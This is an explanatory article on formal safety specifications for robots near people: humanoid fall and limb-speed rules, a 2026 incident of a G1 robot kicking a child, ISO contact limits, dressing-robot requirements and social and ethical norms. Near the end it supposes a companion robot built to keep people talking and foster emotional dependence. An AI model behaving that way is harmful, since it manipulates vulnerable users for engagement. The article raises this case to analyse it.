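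A real G1 robot, tested with boxes in place of a person, recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a hard one. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for these demonstrations. They state that their controller has no formal guarantee and that they didn't study injuries.

### Four rules for a biped near people

A specification for a biped among the public would need at least these rules:

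- Clear zone: G (standing ⇒ fall zone empty)
- Safe power-off: G (power off ⇒ resting)
- Limb speed: G (person within reach ⇒ limb speed ≤ v_max)
- Fall direction: G ((falling ∧ clear direction exists) ⇒ falls that way)

The safe power-off rule is the easiest to prove. The software that switches off the motors can be small, and an engineer can use model checking to show that it never cuts their power until the sensors report that the robot is sitting, kneeling or lying down. She can also prove that the robot sits down while it still has enough charge to do so. The proof can't cover a broken cable. The rule needs an exception for when a hand has trapped somebody's fingers. The arms don't hold the robot up, so a separate switch could cut their power immediately.

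Engineers can prove a limit on limb speed from the robot's dimensions and its motor limits. If the foot is at most 0.7 metres from the hip and 0.35 metres from the knee, its speed relative to the hip can't exceed

0.7·ω_hip + 0.35·ω_knee

where each ω is now the largest turning speed of that joint in radians per second. The movement of the hips has to come on top, which matters a great deal in a spinning kick.

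The speed limit, v_max, is harder to choose. A walking foot is on the ground for about 60% of each stride, so it has to swing forward at an average of 2.5 times the walking speed. A limit of 1 metre per second would therefore hold the robot's walking speed to at most 0.4 metres per second. It might also prevent the quick step the robot needs to avoid falling on someone who has bumped into it. A sensible rule would forbid kicks and fast gestures near people but permit recovery steps. The limit also depends on how much contact force people can tolerate.

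The size of the clear zone is simple to calculate. A robot 1.6 metres tall, with arms that reach 0.4 metres beyond its head, could hit somebody 2.5 metres away if it stumbled forward half a metre before falling. If the fall takes a second, a child running towards the robot at 3 metres per second could be 5.5 metres away when it starts and still be hit. The robot therefore has to be sitting before she comes within 5.5 metres. If sitting down takes two seconds, it must start when she is 11.5 metres away. On most pavements, people would be that close so often that the robot could rarely stand.

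An engineer can prove that the zone is large enough under these assumptions, but not that the robot's sensors will detect everyone in it. In public spaces, a physical barrier or a lighter, shorter robot would probably protect bystanders better than a stronger proof would.

Nobody can yet prove that a full humanoid follows the rule about fall direction. Checking this requires knowing whether the robot could have fallen another way, and Zhang and colleagues say this is unknown for the G1 in their tests. The simulated robot still entered the protected area in about 600 of the 4,096 trials with a push, and some of those intrusions may have been unavoidable.

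### A kick at a show in Xinjiang

In June 2026, a video spread of a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, citing Shanghai Daily, reports that he wasn't seriously hurt and that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted. Libero Quotidiano's *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* reports that children were standing in the front row with no barrier between them and the robot, and that the robot froze after the kick.

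The press coverage doesn't establish whether somebody was operating the robot remotely, and the assumption by some commenters on the video that it was autonomous isn't evidence. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such events as displays of programmed moves and says that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. The robot was therefore most likely running a stored routine, possibly started by an operator. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended", which, if true, means the fault was in the specification.

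A safety filter can block a kick commanded by a remote operator as easily as one from a stored routine.

The robot apparently stayed on its feet, so a guarantee about balance would not have helped. A useful guarantee would have had to cover the area the leg sweeps through and the distance a child can move during the kick. If the leg reaches 0.7 metres and the kick takes 0.6 seconds, a child running in at 3 metres per second could start 2.5 metres away and still be hit. The robot would have to check that this area was empty before each kick, because it might be too late to stop the leg once the kick had started.

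An attendant with a stop button couldn't have protected the boy either. Most people take more than 0.6 seconds to notice a problem and press a button, and a robot that loses power while standing on one leg to kick may fall into the front row. A rope 2.5 metres from the robot would have made the assumption about distance largely true, as a fence does in a factory.

NDTV also describes a school sports day in Xinjiang the month before, at which another robot tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks near the performers. None of the four rules forbids this if the people are just out of reach. A fifth rule could require a fallen robot to switch off its motors within, for example, half a second and keep them off until someone has checked that the area is clear. The ordinary emergency stop works well here because a robot lying on the floor can't fall any further. The rule needs only a tilt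 sensor and a few lines of software, so it is about as easy to prove as the rule on safe power-off.

Lim mentions a third case, in which a dancing G1 swung its arm and injured a child at a festival in Shanxi province in March. If the report is accurate, the limb-speed rule applies directly. These incidents suggest that show organisers should deal with moving limbs first, even though most of the research concerns balance and walking into things.

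### Standards for factories, and a gap outside them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. A June 2026 copy of ISO's project page lists it as a committee draft that national standards bodies were still reviewing. The standard covers legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, and it states that they "could become unstable in the absence of power". Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

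The standard fills a gap in existing industrial standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around.

But the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The draft doesn't cover the robot in Xinjiang because it was performing for the public. If an operator was steering that robot, the second exclusion would apply too. For homes and other non-industrial places, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots more generally.

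China has started to plan standards for a wider range of uses. Early in 2026 it released a national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. Safety and ethics form one of the system's six parts, and China is also drafting an ethical standard. A standards system mostly lists the standards that experts should write, so it doesn't by itself set how far children must stay from a robot at a show. A rule requiring a clear zone around robots at public performances would be a good early addition, because organisers could follow it with a tape measure and a rope.

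## How much contact is allowed when robots hand over objects or assist the body

A robot that hands someone a mug or pulls a sleeve over her arm has to come within her reach, so it can't be roped off like a robot at a show. Researchers call such tasks joint action, because the person and the robot have to coordinate their movements. The specification for a robot that dresses people has to set out how hard the robot may touch someone, on which part of the body and for how long. A rule against all contact would be easy to write in temporal logic, but it would stop the robot from working.

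### Why a handover can't keep its distance

Factory engineers have a formula for keeping robots away from people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, take it from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot must slow down or stop before anyone comes closer than the protective separation distance:

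S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for the distance a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

A robot that brakes evenly moves at half its original speed, on average, while it brakes. With this simplification, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses, the first three terms become

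v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·(T_r + T_s/2)

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time.

Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in factories, and the robot moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time she covers 0.64 metres and the robot covers 0.25, so the robot has to begin stopping when she is 0.89 metres away, not counting the margins. An adult's arm is about 0.7 metres long, so she can't reach the mug while the robot is still moving.

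Most of the required distance comes from the person's speed, so slowing the robot down has a limited effect. Even a very slow robot that could stop instantly would need 16 centimetres, because she moves that far during its reaction time. A robot could obey the formula by holding out the mug, stopping and waiting for her to take it. That would work for some handovers, but a robot can't help her into a sleeve without moving while it touches her.

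### Limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066 also allows power and force limiting, in which a moving robot may touch somebody as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body. ISO has since incorporated much of the specification into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

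In the 2016 specification, the limit for a sustained force on the hand or chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit doubles for the brief peak at the start of an impact. To turn a force into a speed, engineers treat the body part as a spring. A force F compresses a spring of stiffness k until it has absorbed the energy

E = F²/2k

as Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) explain in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, so a peak of 280 newtons corresponds to about 1.6 joules. It also assumes that the body part absorbs all the energy of the collision, which is

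½·v²·m_h·m_r/(m_h + m_r)

where v is the speed at which the two meet, m_h is the mass of the body part and m_r is the mass that the robot effectively brings to the contact.

A robot arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms is allowed to touch a person's chest at about 0.9 metres per second if the person's trunk weighs 40 kilograms. The limit for the face is 0.11 joules, which reduces the allowed speed to about 0.3 metres per second. This difference matters for children, because an arm at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face. Hitting a face at the speed allowed for a chest would deliver about eight times the energy allowed for the face.

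According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically set one constant robot speed based on the most restrictive collision that could happen in a workplace. Among the public, that would usually be a collision with someone's face, so the robot would have to move slowly nearly all the time.

The allowed speed also depends on whether the body part can move away. The same arm can hit a free hand at up to about 1.4 metres per second without exceeding the hand's limit of 0.49 joules. If the hand is lying on a table, the maximum speed drops to about 0.5 metres per second, because the hand can't move with the arm.

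Sharp edges reduce the allowed speed much further. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite laboratory tests in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from a sharp object pressing on a trapped hand. They use a limit of 0.02 joules for an edge, which limits this arm to about 0.1 metres per second. ISO's reduced-speed mode treats contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe for blunt robots, but at that speed the arm carries about 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for an edge.

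### Whose pain the limits describe

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a small, flat metal stamp against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The force limits come from a review of earlier research and are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury, such as a bruise.

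None of the volunteers were children or frail. The limits also cover pressing, whereas a sleeve mostly pulls and rubs, and old skin can tear under a pull that a younger person would barely notice. In people who take blood thinners, a small knock can cause a large bruise. Someone who has lost feeling after a stroke may not feel enough pain to be warned of an injury, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to say that the robot is hurting her.

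The frequency of contact also matters. A factory worker might bump into a robot arm a few times a year, but a robot that dresses someone touches the same elbow twice a day. The adult limits may be suitable for some of these people, but the Mainz data can't show whether they are.

### Checking possible contacts in advance

A safety filter can apply energy limits while a robot works. Thumm and colleagues built one for a robot arm and called it SARA shield. Like the parcel robot's filter, it allows each new step of movement only if the arm could still brake safely afterwards. To check this, it repeats the following steps 167 times a second:

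1. It computes the reachable sets of each part of the arm and each part of the person's body, assuming that no part of her body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second.
2. If the sets don't overlap, no contact is possible, and the arm carries on.
3. If they do overlap, the filter checks whether the arm could trap her against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. It can rule this out if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the surface.
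4. It compares the arm's energy with the limit for a free or a trapped body part. If the energy would be too high at any point, the arm brakes.

Telling contact with a free hand from contact that traps it matters because the limit for an edge touching a free hand is 0.375 joules, nearly 19 times the limit for a trapped one.

To test the filter, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to an arm that wasn't moving. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would have completed during each of the 30 recordings. The averages for a blunt tool were:

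| Safety method | Planned movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Use reachable sets to prevent all contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The simulation might have been unrealistic because the people in the recordings weren't reacting to a moving robot. In a repeat of the comparison with a real moving arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the movement, and the filter that prevented all contact completed 55.9%.

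They also drove the arm into a device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, testing four tool shapes on five body parts with five impacts for each combination. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the filter controls the energy of an impact, but not that the limits prevent injury. Some of the limits come from experiments on animal dewclaws, which the researchers assume are similar to human skin.

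Their proof also makes assumptions that would be harder to justify in a home. The filter has to locate the person's body to within a known error, which the researchers did with a motion-tracking system. A robot pulling on a sleeve may not be able to see the arm inside it. The proof also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into painful contact, but someone getting dressed has to push her arm into a sleeve the robot is holding. The proof covers the peak force of an impact, not how long the robot keeps pressing afterwards. The researchers added a simple reaction to sustained force, which took up to a tenth of a second to respond.

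### What a handover has to specify

A robot can satisfy every contact limit and still drop the mug. If it lets go too early, the mug falls, and if it lets go too late, the person has to wrestle it away. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point to earlier work that specified handovers in signal temporal logic, the version with deadlines and measured quantities. A simple specification of this kind might contain three rules:

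- No early release: G (released ⇒ person holding)
- Prompt release: G (person holding and pulling ⇒ F[0, 0.5] released)
- Gentle contact: G (force on hand ≤ 20 newtons)

The half second and the 20 newtons are only examples. An engineer could prove that a controller obeys these rules if the robot's sensors can distinguish a firm grip from a light touch. A robot that obeys them could still hand hot tea to a toddler, so the specification would also need a rule about which objects each person may receive.

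Signal temporal logic can also measure how well a robot meets a rule, which Tumova and colleagues call robustness. For a rule that must always hold, robustness is the smallest margin at any moment. Under the third rule's limit of 20 newtons, a peak force of 14 newtons on the hand gives a robustness of 6, and a peak of 23 gives −3. A monitor that records these values could show that a robot's margin is shrinking from week to week, before it breaks the rule. To combine the three rules into a single number, an engineer would first have to decide how to weigh newtons against seconds.

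*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes how Matt Webster and colleagues combined model checking, simulation and laboratory experiments to verify safety and liveness requirements for a handover in a collaborative manufacturing task. When the methods disagree, the researchers revise their models or requirements and try again. Combining the methods this way is more useful than running three separate tests, because a failure in the laboratory can reveal a false assumption in the proof.

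For service robots in healthcare, Livia Lestingi and colleagues modelled people, robots and their decisions as hybrid automata, which combine distinct modes with continuously changing quantities. A modelled patient might switch between walking and resting while her tiredness rises and falls. They assessed safety and mission success using statistical model checking, which estimates a probability by running the model many times with random variation. Estimating a probability to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 2,400 runs. The estimate could still be far off for a real patient who tires faster than the modelled one.

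### The hazards of putting on a sleeve

Chakraborty and colleagues at the University of Manchester worked on a robot that helps people dress. It finds the garment, prepares it, approaches the user and guides her arm into it. An earlier team had studied what could go wrong at each stage, including human error and the robot acting too early, too late, wrongly or not at all. Three of the four Manchester researchers had then helped turn these hazards into 146 requirements in ordinary English.

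The Manchester researchers rewrote all 146 with FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. One requirement is that the robot stops when it loses track of the user. Slightly simplified, it becomes

G (tracking lost ⇒ motion stopped)

The researchers split sentences that contained several duties and combined those that meant the same thing, which left 117 different formal requirements. For example, two hazards from different stages of dressing both led to the rule that the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision. The researchers kept a record of every original hazard so that an engineer who later changes a rule can see why it exists.

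Seventy percent of the formal requirements concern either quick reactions or the order of events. Forty-four use "immediately" and 38 use "before", as in the rule that the robot must not treat the task as complete before it has dressed the user correctly. In the logic, "immediately" means at the same step of the model's clock. A real robot takes time to stop, so somebody still has to decide how many milliseconds count as immediate.

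The researchers also had to replace vague words with numbers. "In a timely manner" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five clock steps in another. "A high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot detects a potential collision with the user. The numbers came from an expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. The researchers spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying the requirements with this expert.

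These numbers are a reasonable start for a laboratory, but they seem too weak for a home. At 0.9, the robot could miss one potential collision in ten, or about three a month if one arose each day. Thirty seconds is also a long time to wait for a correction if the sleeve has caught on somebody's thumb. Still, the formal wording was useful even before anyone had proved anything, because nobody could have raised these objections to "timely" and "high accuracy".

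The researchers then checked, one category at a time, whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that some controller could satisfy all of them whatever happened around it. In the safety category, the checking software crashed on one group of related requirements, ran out of time on two more, and found four that no controller could satisfy from the first moment. The cause was missing assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings start out. Three other categories had similar problems. Only two categories passed without problems, and one of those contained a single requirement.

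The check also found a genuine conflict. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others said that if the user's speech was incomplete or there was too much background noise, the robot had to use another kind of input, such as a gesture, before confirming. If somebody mumbled an ambiguous command, the robot would have to confirm it at once and also wait for the extra input. The researchers suggested a rule that removes the duty to confirm immediately and requires the extra input first. They ran the check again but don't report whether the change resolved every conflict.

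Even when requirements don't conflict, a formula can lose part of their meaning. One original requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while speaking, and another was that it stop speaking when she spoke. Both became the same formula, which requires only that the robot stop speaking once it has detected speech. A robot that never listened would satisfy this formula, which would be a serious flaw if the user was saying "that hurts".

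An engineer can turn a simpler requirement into a verified program. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used the same NASA tool for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. They verified the program that enforces this rule, then tested the whole robot in simulation and in a laboratory. The same rule would prevent a dressing robot from doing its job, because it works within 5 centimetres of a person most of the time.

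### Helping without helping too much

A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright while helping as little as possible, and the help she needs changes during the day. Suppose her knee needs a torque of 60 newton-metres to stand up from a chair, and she can produce 40 in the morning and 30 in the evening. A robot that always adds 30 keeps her safe, but in the morning it supplies 10 newton-metres that she could have produced herself. If it always adds 20, she may fall back in the evening.

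The obvious specification requires the robot to give a person at least as much help as she needs, and at most slightly more. *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (Schlossman, Kim and colleagues, 2019) sets both kinds of bound for a robot that brings a worker new tasks. Because too little work can bore the worker and too much can stress her, the robot had to keep her backlog above 0% and no higher than 87% of her workstation's capacity.

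The researchers modelled the worker as clearing her backlog at an uncertain rate and used synthesis software to build a controller for the robot. Each delivery added 50 percentage points to the backlog, so the robot had to arrive after it fell to about 37% but before it ran out. The software took under five seconds to find a controller, which the researchers then ran on a real robot. The guarantee holds only if she works at a rate within the model's range and the backlog starts between 30% and about 87%. No controller could keep the backlog within the bounds if it started outside that range.

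Backlog is easy to count, but a patient's missing strength isn't. The robot can measure how hard she pushes while it is helping, but not how hard she could push without it. Some patients also make less effort once they feel the robot taking over. A usable specification therefore needs something the robot can observe, such as whether her leg is keeping up with the exercise:

- Support: G (falling behind ⇒ F[0, 0.2] help increased)
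- Restraint: G (keeping up ⇒ F[0, 10] (help reduced ∨ no help ∨ falling behind))

where ∨ means "or". The robot keeps reducing its help until her leg starts to lag, then adds some back. It repeatedly tests how much she can do instead of relying on a model of her strength. The rule about staying upright has to rank above both, and the robot must be able to support her fully if her leg gives way. That makes it strong enough to hurt her, so it also needs limits on force and on how far it may bend her knee.

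An engineer could probably prove that the robot will withdraw its help according to these rules for a given range of patients, but the proof wouldn't show that patients recover faster. Only a clinical trial can test whether they do, and it might show that ten seconds is too soon for someone who is tired or afraid of falling.

### Which rules apply outside the factory

The new edition of ISO 10218 doesn't specify how hard these robots may touch people. Hartmann and colleagues note that its first part excludes service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home, medical robots, prostheses, and equipment for lifting or carrying people. A manufacturer could apply the standard's contact limits to a dressing robot, but meeting them wouldn't show that the limits are suitable for the people it dresses.

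ISO 13482 comes closer because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including those that do household tasks, physically assist people or carry them. It excludes medical devices, so a rehabilitation robot for patients usually falls under medical standards. The 2014 edition came out two years before ISO/TS 15066, so it couldn't use the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly.

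The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to address the risks of contact between people and machines that share a space, including psychological stress. An independent body must also assess certain safety systems whose behaviour changes through machine learning. The regulation doesn't set limits in newtons or require a formal proof. Manufacturers normally rely on technical standards to show that they comply, so gaps in those standards matter.

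### How to find limits for the public

Researchers could repeat the Mainz measurements with older people, people with disabilities and, with suitable ethical safeguards, children. To be 95% confident that a given pressure hurts fewer than one frail person in a hundred, they would have to test it at one point on the body in 299 frail people, with none reporting pain. They should also measure pulling and rubbing, because a sleeve pulls and rubs thin skin.

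Researchers can't ethically press on frail people until they bruise. But human carers already dress them, and sensors in a sleeve could record the forces that carers use. Comparing these forces with care records of bruises and skin tears would show which forces usually cause no harm. It would also help set a realistic limit for the robot, which might be unable to finish dressing someone if it had to use far less force than a gentle carer.

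The remaining choice is how much discomfort to allow, and measurement can't settle it. A patient may accept a painful stretch because it helps her walk again, but someone who brushes against a delivery robot's arm gains nothing from the contact. The user of a dressing robot and her carer could therefore set its contact limits together, within a maximum based on injury data, and she could lower them at any time. A robot that hands things to strangers can't ask each of them beforehand, so its limits should be low enough for the most easily hurt people it is likely to meet.

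## Which social norms can be written as rules for a robot

A robot can stay within every limit on force and still behave badly. For example, a robot at an airport information desk shouldn't talk over a traveller who is asking it a question. In temporal logic, this norm might be

G (person speaking ⇒ robot silent)

If a fire breaks out while the traveller is describing her lost suitcase, this rule forbids the robot from warning her until she has finished. An exception repairs it:

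G ((person speaking ∧ ¬emergency) ⇒ robot silent)

This version permits a warning but does not require one, so a robot that stayed silent during the fire would still obey it. The engineer also has to add a duty, such as G (emergency ⇒ F[0, 2] warning given).

The robot also breaks the rule whenever the traveller starts speaking while the robot is in the middle of a sentence. It can be certain of obeying only if it never speaks. Whether someone has interrupted depends on who started first, so a better rule would forbid the robot from starting to speak while the traveller is speaking, and require it to fall silent within half a second if she starts while it is speaking.

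None of these formulas defines "speaking", so an engineer can prove that the robot obeys the formula without having decided what counts as speaking. Someone who murmurs "mm-hm" usually wants the robot to go on. A deaf traveller who is signing makes no sound. Someone with a stammer may pause for several seconds before finishing her sentence. If the robot treats one second of silence as the end of her turn, it will cut her off, but if it waits for four seconds, other travellers may think it has broken down.

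### Checking a conversation design

Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues used the simple form of the rule in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018). Their program, RoVer, checks a robot's conversation for breaches of social norms while a designer is still working on it. The designer assembles the conversation from ready-made blocks, such as greeting, asking, waiting and handing over an object. Each block is a small diagram of what the robot and the person may do next, including the possibility that the person ignores the robot. A model checker searches every path through the assembled diagram.

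In one design, a delivery robot said goodbye while a waiting block prompted the person to speak. RoVer detected that the robot might talk over the person. Turning off the prompt fixed the problem.

Another of RoVer's rules stops the robot from speaking in two blocks in a row before the person is ready. It addresses a problem researchers had seen with a hospital delivery robot that kept trying to get the staff's attention. Staff in a unit where interruptions were unwelcome found the robot disruptive, but those in a unit with more time for it called it friendly. The rule would have helped only in the first unit, so a designer has to know where the robot will work before choosing its norms.

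To test RoVer, the researchers asked nine students to design a conversation for an information robot at the entrance to a university building. Afterwards, five of the students saw the model checker's results, and the other four searched for errors by hand. The five judged the number of errors in their designs more accurately and found the errors easier to locate and understand. But they weren't significantly faster at fixing them, and their finished designs weren't significantly better.

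The study had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also didn't test the conversations on anyone, so it can't show whether visitors would have noticed a difference.

RoVer also gives false alarms, because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. Porfirio and colleagues suggest adding probabilities, which would help because designers who see many warnings about rare events may start to ignore all warnings.

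### When, then, unless

A robot that looks after someone at home needs rules with more exceptions. Ethicists, lawyers, carers and engineers have been writing such rules in a format called SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z".

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues work through an example for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers chose its tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules are, in plain English:

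- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes.

If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires the robot to call within the next two minutes, while the fall rule forbids it from calling for the next three. A model checker can find this conflict automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves the robot time to call before the deadline.

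The rules are then consistent, but the robot might still wait up to a minute to report a fire because the user didn't want help getting up. Lifting the ban as soon as the alarm sounds would be better. The same researchers also describe a runtime check that gives the fire rule priority. A consistency check would accept either repair, so a person has to notice that one is worse.

The fall rule has a more serious fault, which a different checking tool can find. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot treats her silence as a refusal and doesn't call for help. The repaired rule applies the ban on calling without assent only if she is responsive, so the robot must also be able to tell whether she is. Even then, a person with dementia might break her hip and answer "I'm fine". The robot would count her as responsive and unwilling, and the rule would give it no duty to call anyone.

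Faults like these are common. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues report 62 problems in 233 rules, or about one for every four rules. The rules came from nine case studies, which included care robots, factory robots and drones that detect tree disease. The paper's tool checks for rules that contradict or duplicate each other, rules that stop the robot from doing its job, and sets of rules that allow something their writers wanted to prevent.

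One example rule requires a robot to start dressing someone within ten minutes of her request, unless the curtains are open. The exception protects her privacy, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do instead. If she is undressed and the curtains are open, the rule doesn't require the robot to help her at all. The robot needs a second rule that requires it to close the curtains first.

Even the word "unless" can cause errors. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If she is highly distressed, it opens them anyway. An engineer who translated "unless" as "or" might combine the two exceptions in either of these ways:

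open ∨ undressed ∨ distressed

(open ∨ undressed) ∧ (open ∨ distressed)

If she is undressed but calm, the formula with ∧ requires the robot to open the curtains, while the other formula lets it leave them closed. The paper avoids this problem by making each exception override the one before it. It also uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "she is highly distressed" can be partly true, but someone still has to decide how distressed she must be before the robot opens the curtains.

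Some conflicts come from values rather than wording. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a user who asks a robot to stop monitoring her vital signs while it assesses her risk as high. Software can detect this conflict, but people have to decide whether her privacy or her safety comes first, much as they have to rank conflicting traffic rules. Calinescu and colleagues think that if the people involved can't agree on the requirements, developers may have to cancel the robot. That seems right for a robot that would be alone with a vulnerable person, because its software will apply somebody's answer even if nobody else has agreed to it.

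### Walking past people

On a pavement, most norms concern space. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention work that encodes them for a type of constraint solver, which takes a list of logical and numerical conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or reports that none exist.

For example, a delivery robot 0.55 metres wide meets a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide. Both keep 0.1 metres from the edges of the pavement, and the robot must leave her a gap of at least half a metre. If the pavement is two metres wide, the gap can be up to 0.75 metres, so the robot may pass. If the pavement narrows to 1.5 metres, the gap is at most 0.25 metres, and the robot cannot pass without breaking a rule. It then needs a rule about who gives way, such as waiting at the last wide spot. The parcel robot would have to stop on both pavements, because it must be stationary whenever somebody is within a metre.

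Other norms involve time as well as distance. A robot that travels three metres behind someone at her own walking speed isn't too close, but at night she may feel that it is following her. Signal temporal logic can express a limit on this:

G ¬ G[0, 60] (robot within 5 metres behind the same person)

One possible rule is that the robot must never stay within five metres behind the same person for a full minute. To obey it, the robot has to recognise that person from one moment to the next, so it must keep some record of what they look like, at least briefly. It also has to be able to drop back, which is easy on a quiet street but may be impossible in a crowd, where there will always be someone just ahead and nobody will mind the robot being close behind them.

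A rule against passing between two people in conversation is harder to apply because the robot has to judge who is together. Two people standing 1.5 metres apart might be friends, or they might be strangers waiting for a bus.

### China's planned rules for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list the rules it would contain. The drafters have 18 months to write the standard, and the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The plan is a useful test of what a formal rule can express, because it was presumably written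 with people's welfare in mind rather than temporal logic.

News reports already differ about one of the simplest rules, which is that the robot must identify itself as a robot. ABC Color describes a disclosure when someone switches the robot on. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes identification for as long as the robot is on, and Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) adds periodic reminders. As formulas, these are clearly different requirements:

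- G (switched on ⇒ F[0, 5] announced)
- G (on ⇒ label visible)
- G (on ⇒ F[0, 1800] reminded)

The five seconds and the half hour are only examples. An announcement at the start would not inform a visitor who arrives an hour later. A permanent label would, unless she is blind. A spoken reminder would work for a blind visitor, but it could interrupt her, so it would need its own exception. To write the rule as a formula, the drafters would have to choose between these versions or combine them.

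A monitor could check several of the planned rules once somebody has defined their terms:

| Planned rule | What a monitor could check | What people must define |
|---|---|---|
| Identify itself as a robot | The label is on, or the reminder came on time | How often and in what form |
| Turn off the emotional mode with one touch | The mode goes off at once and stays off | Which behaviour is part of the mode |
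| Get the user's confirmation before intimate contact | A confirmation came before the contact | What is intimate, and how long a confirmation lasts |
| Encrypt biometric data and delete data on time | Storage and deletion records | The time limits |
| Protect privacy automatically in private settings | The camera is off in listed rooms | Which settings are private |
| Limit excessive emotional companionship | Hours of use | How much is excessive |
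| Don't encourage emotional dependence | Nothing directly | What dependence is, and when the robot has caused it |

The one-touch switch is probably the easiest to verify if the emotional mode is a separate piece of software. If a language model produces everything the robot says, there may be no separate mode to turn off.

The rule about intimate contact is only partly checkable. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions many times a second. Neither timescale seems right for a robot that washes someone with dementia. Consent given in the morning may not cover the evening, but asking before every movement would make the wash unbearable.

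The rule against encouraging dependence is different because it concerns cause and effect. A widow might talk to her robot for four hours a day because it has manipulated her, or because hardly anyone else visits. To find out whether the robot was the cause, researchers would have to compare people like her who were given different robots.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules, the format used for care robots, govern how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall objectives. A robot built to keep people talking could follow these rules and still encourage dependence, even if each of its replies was harmless.

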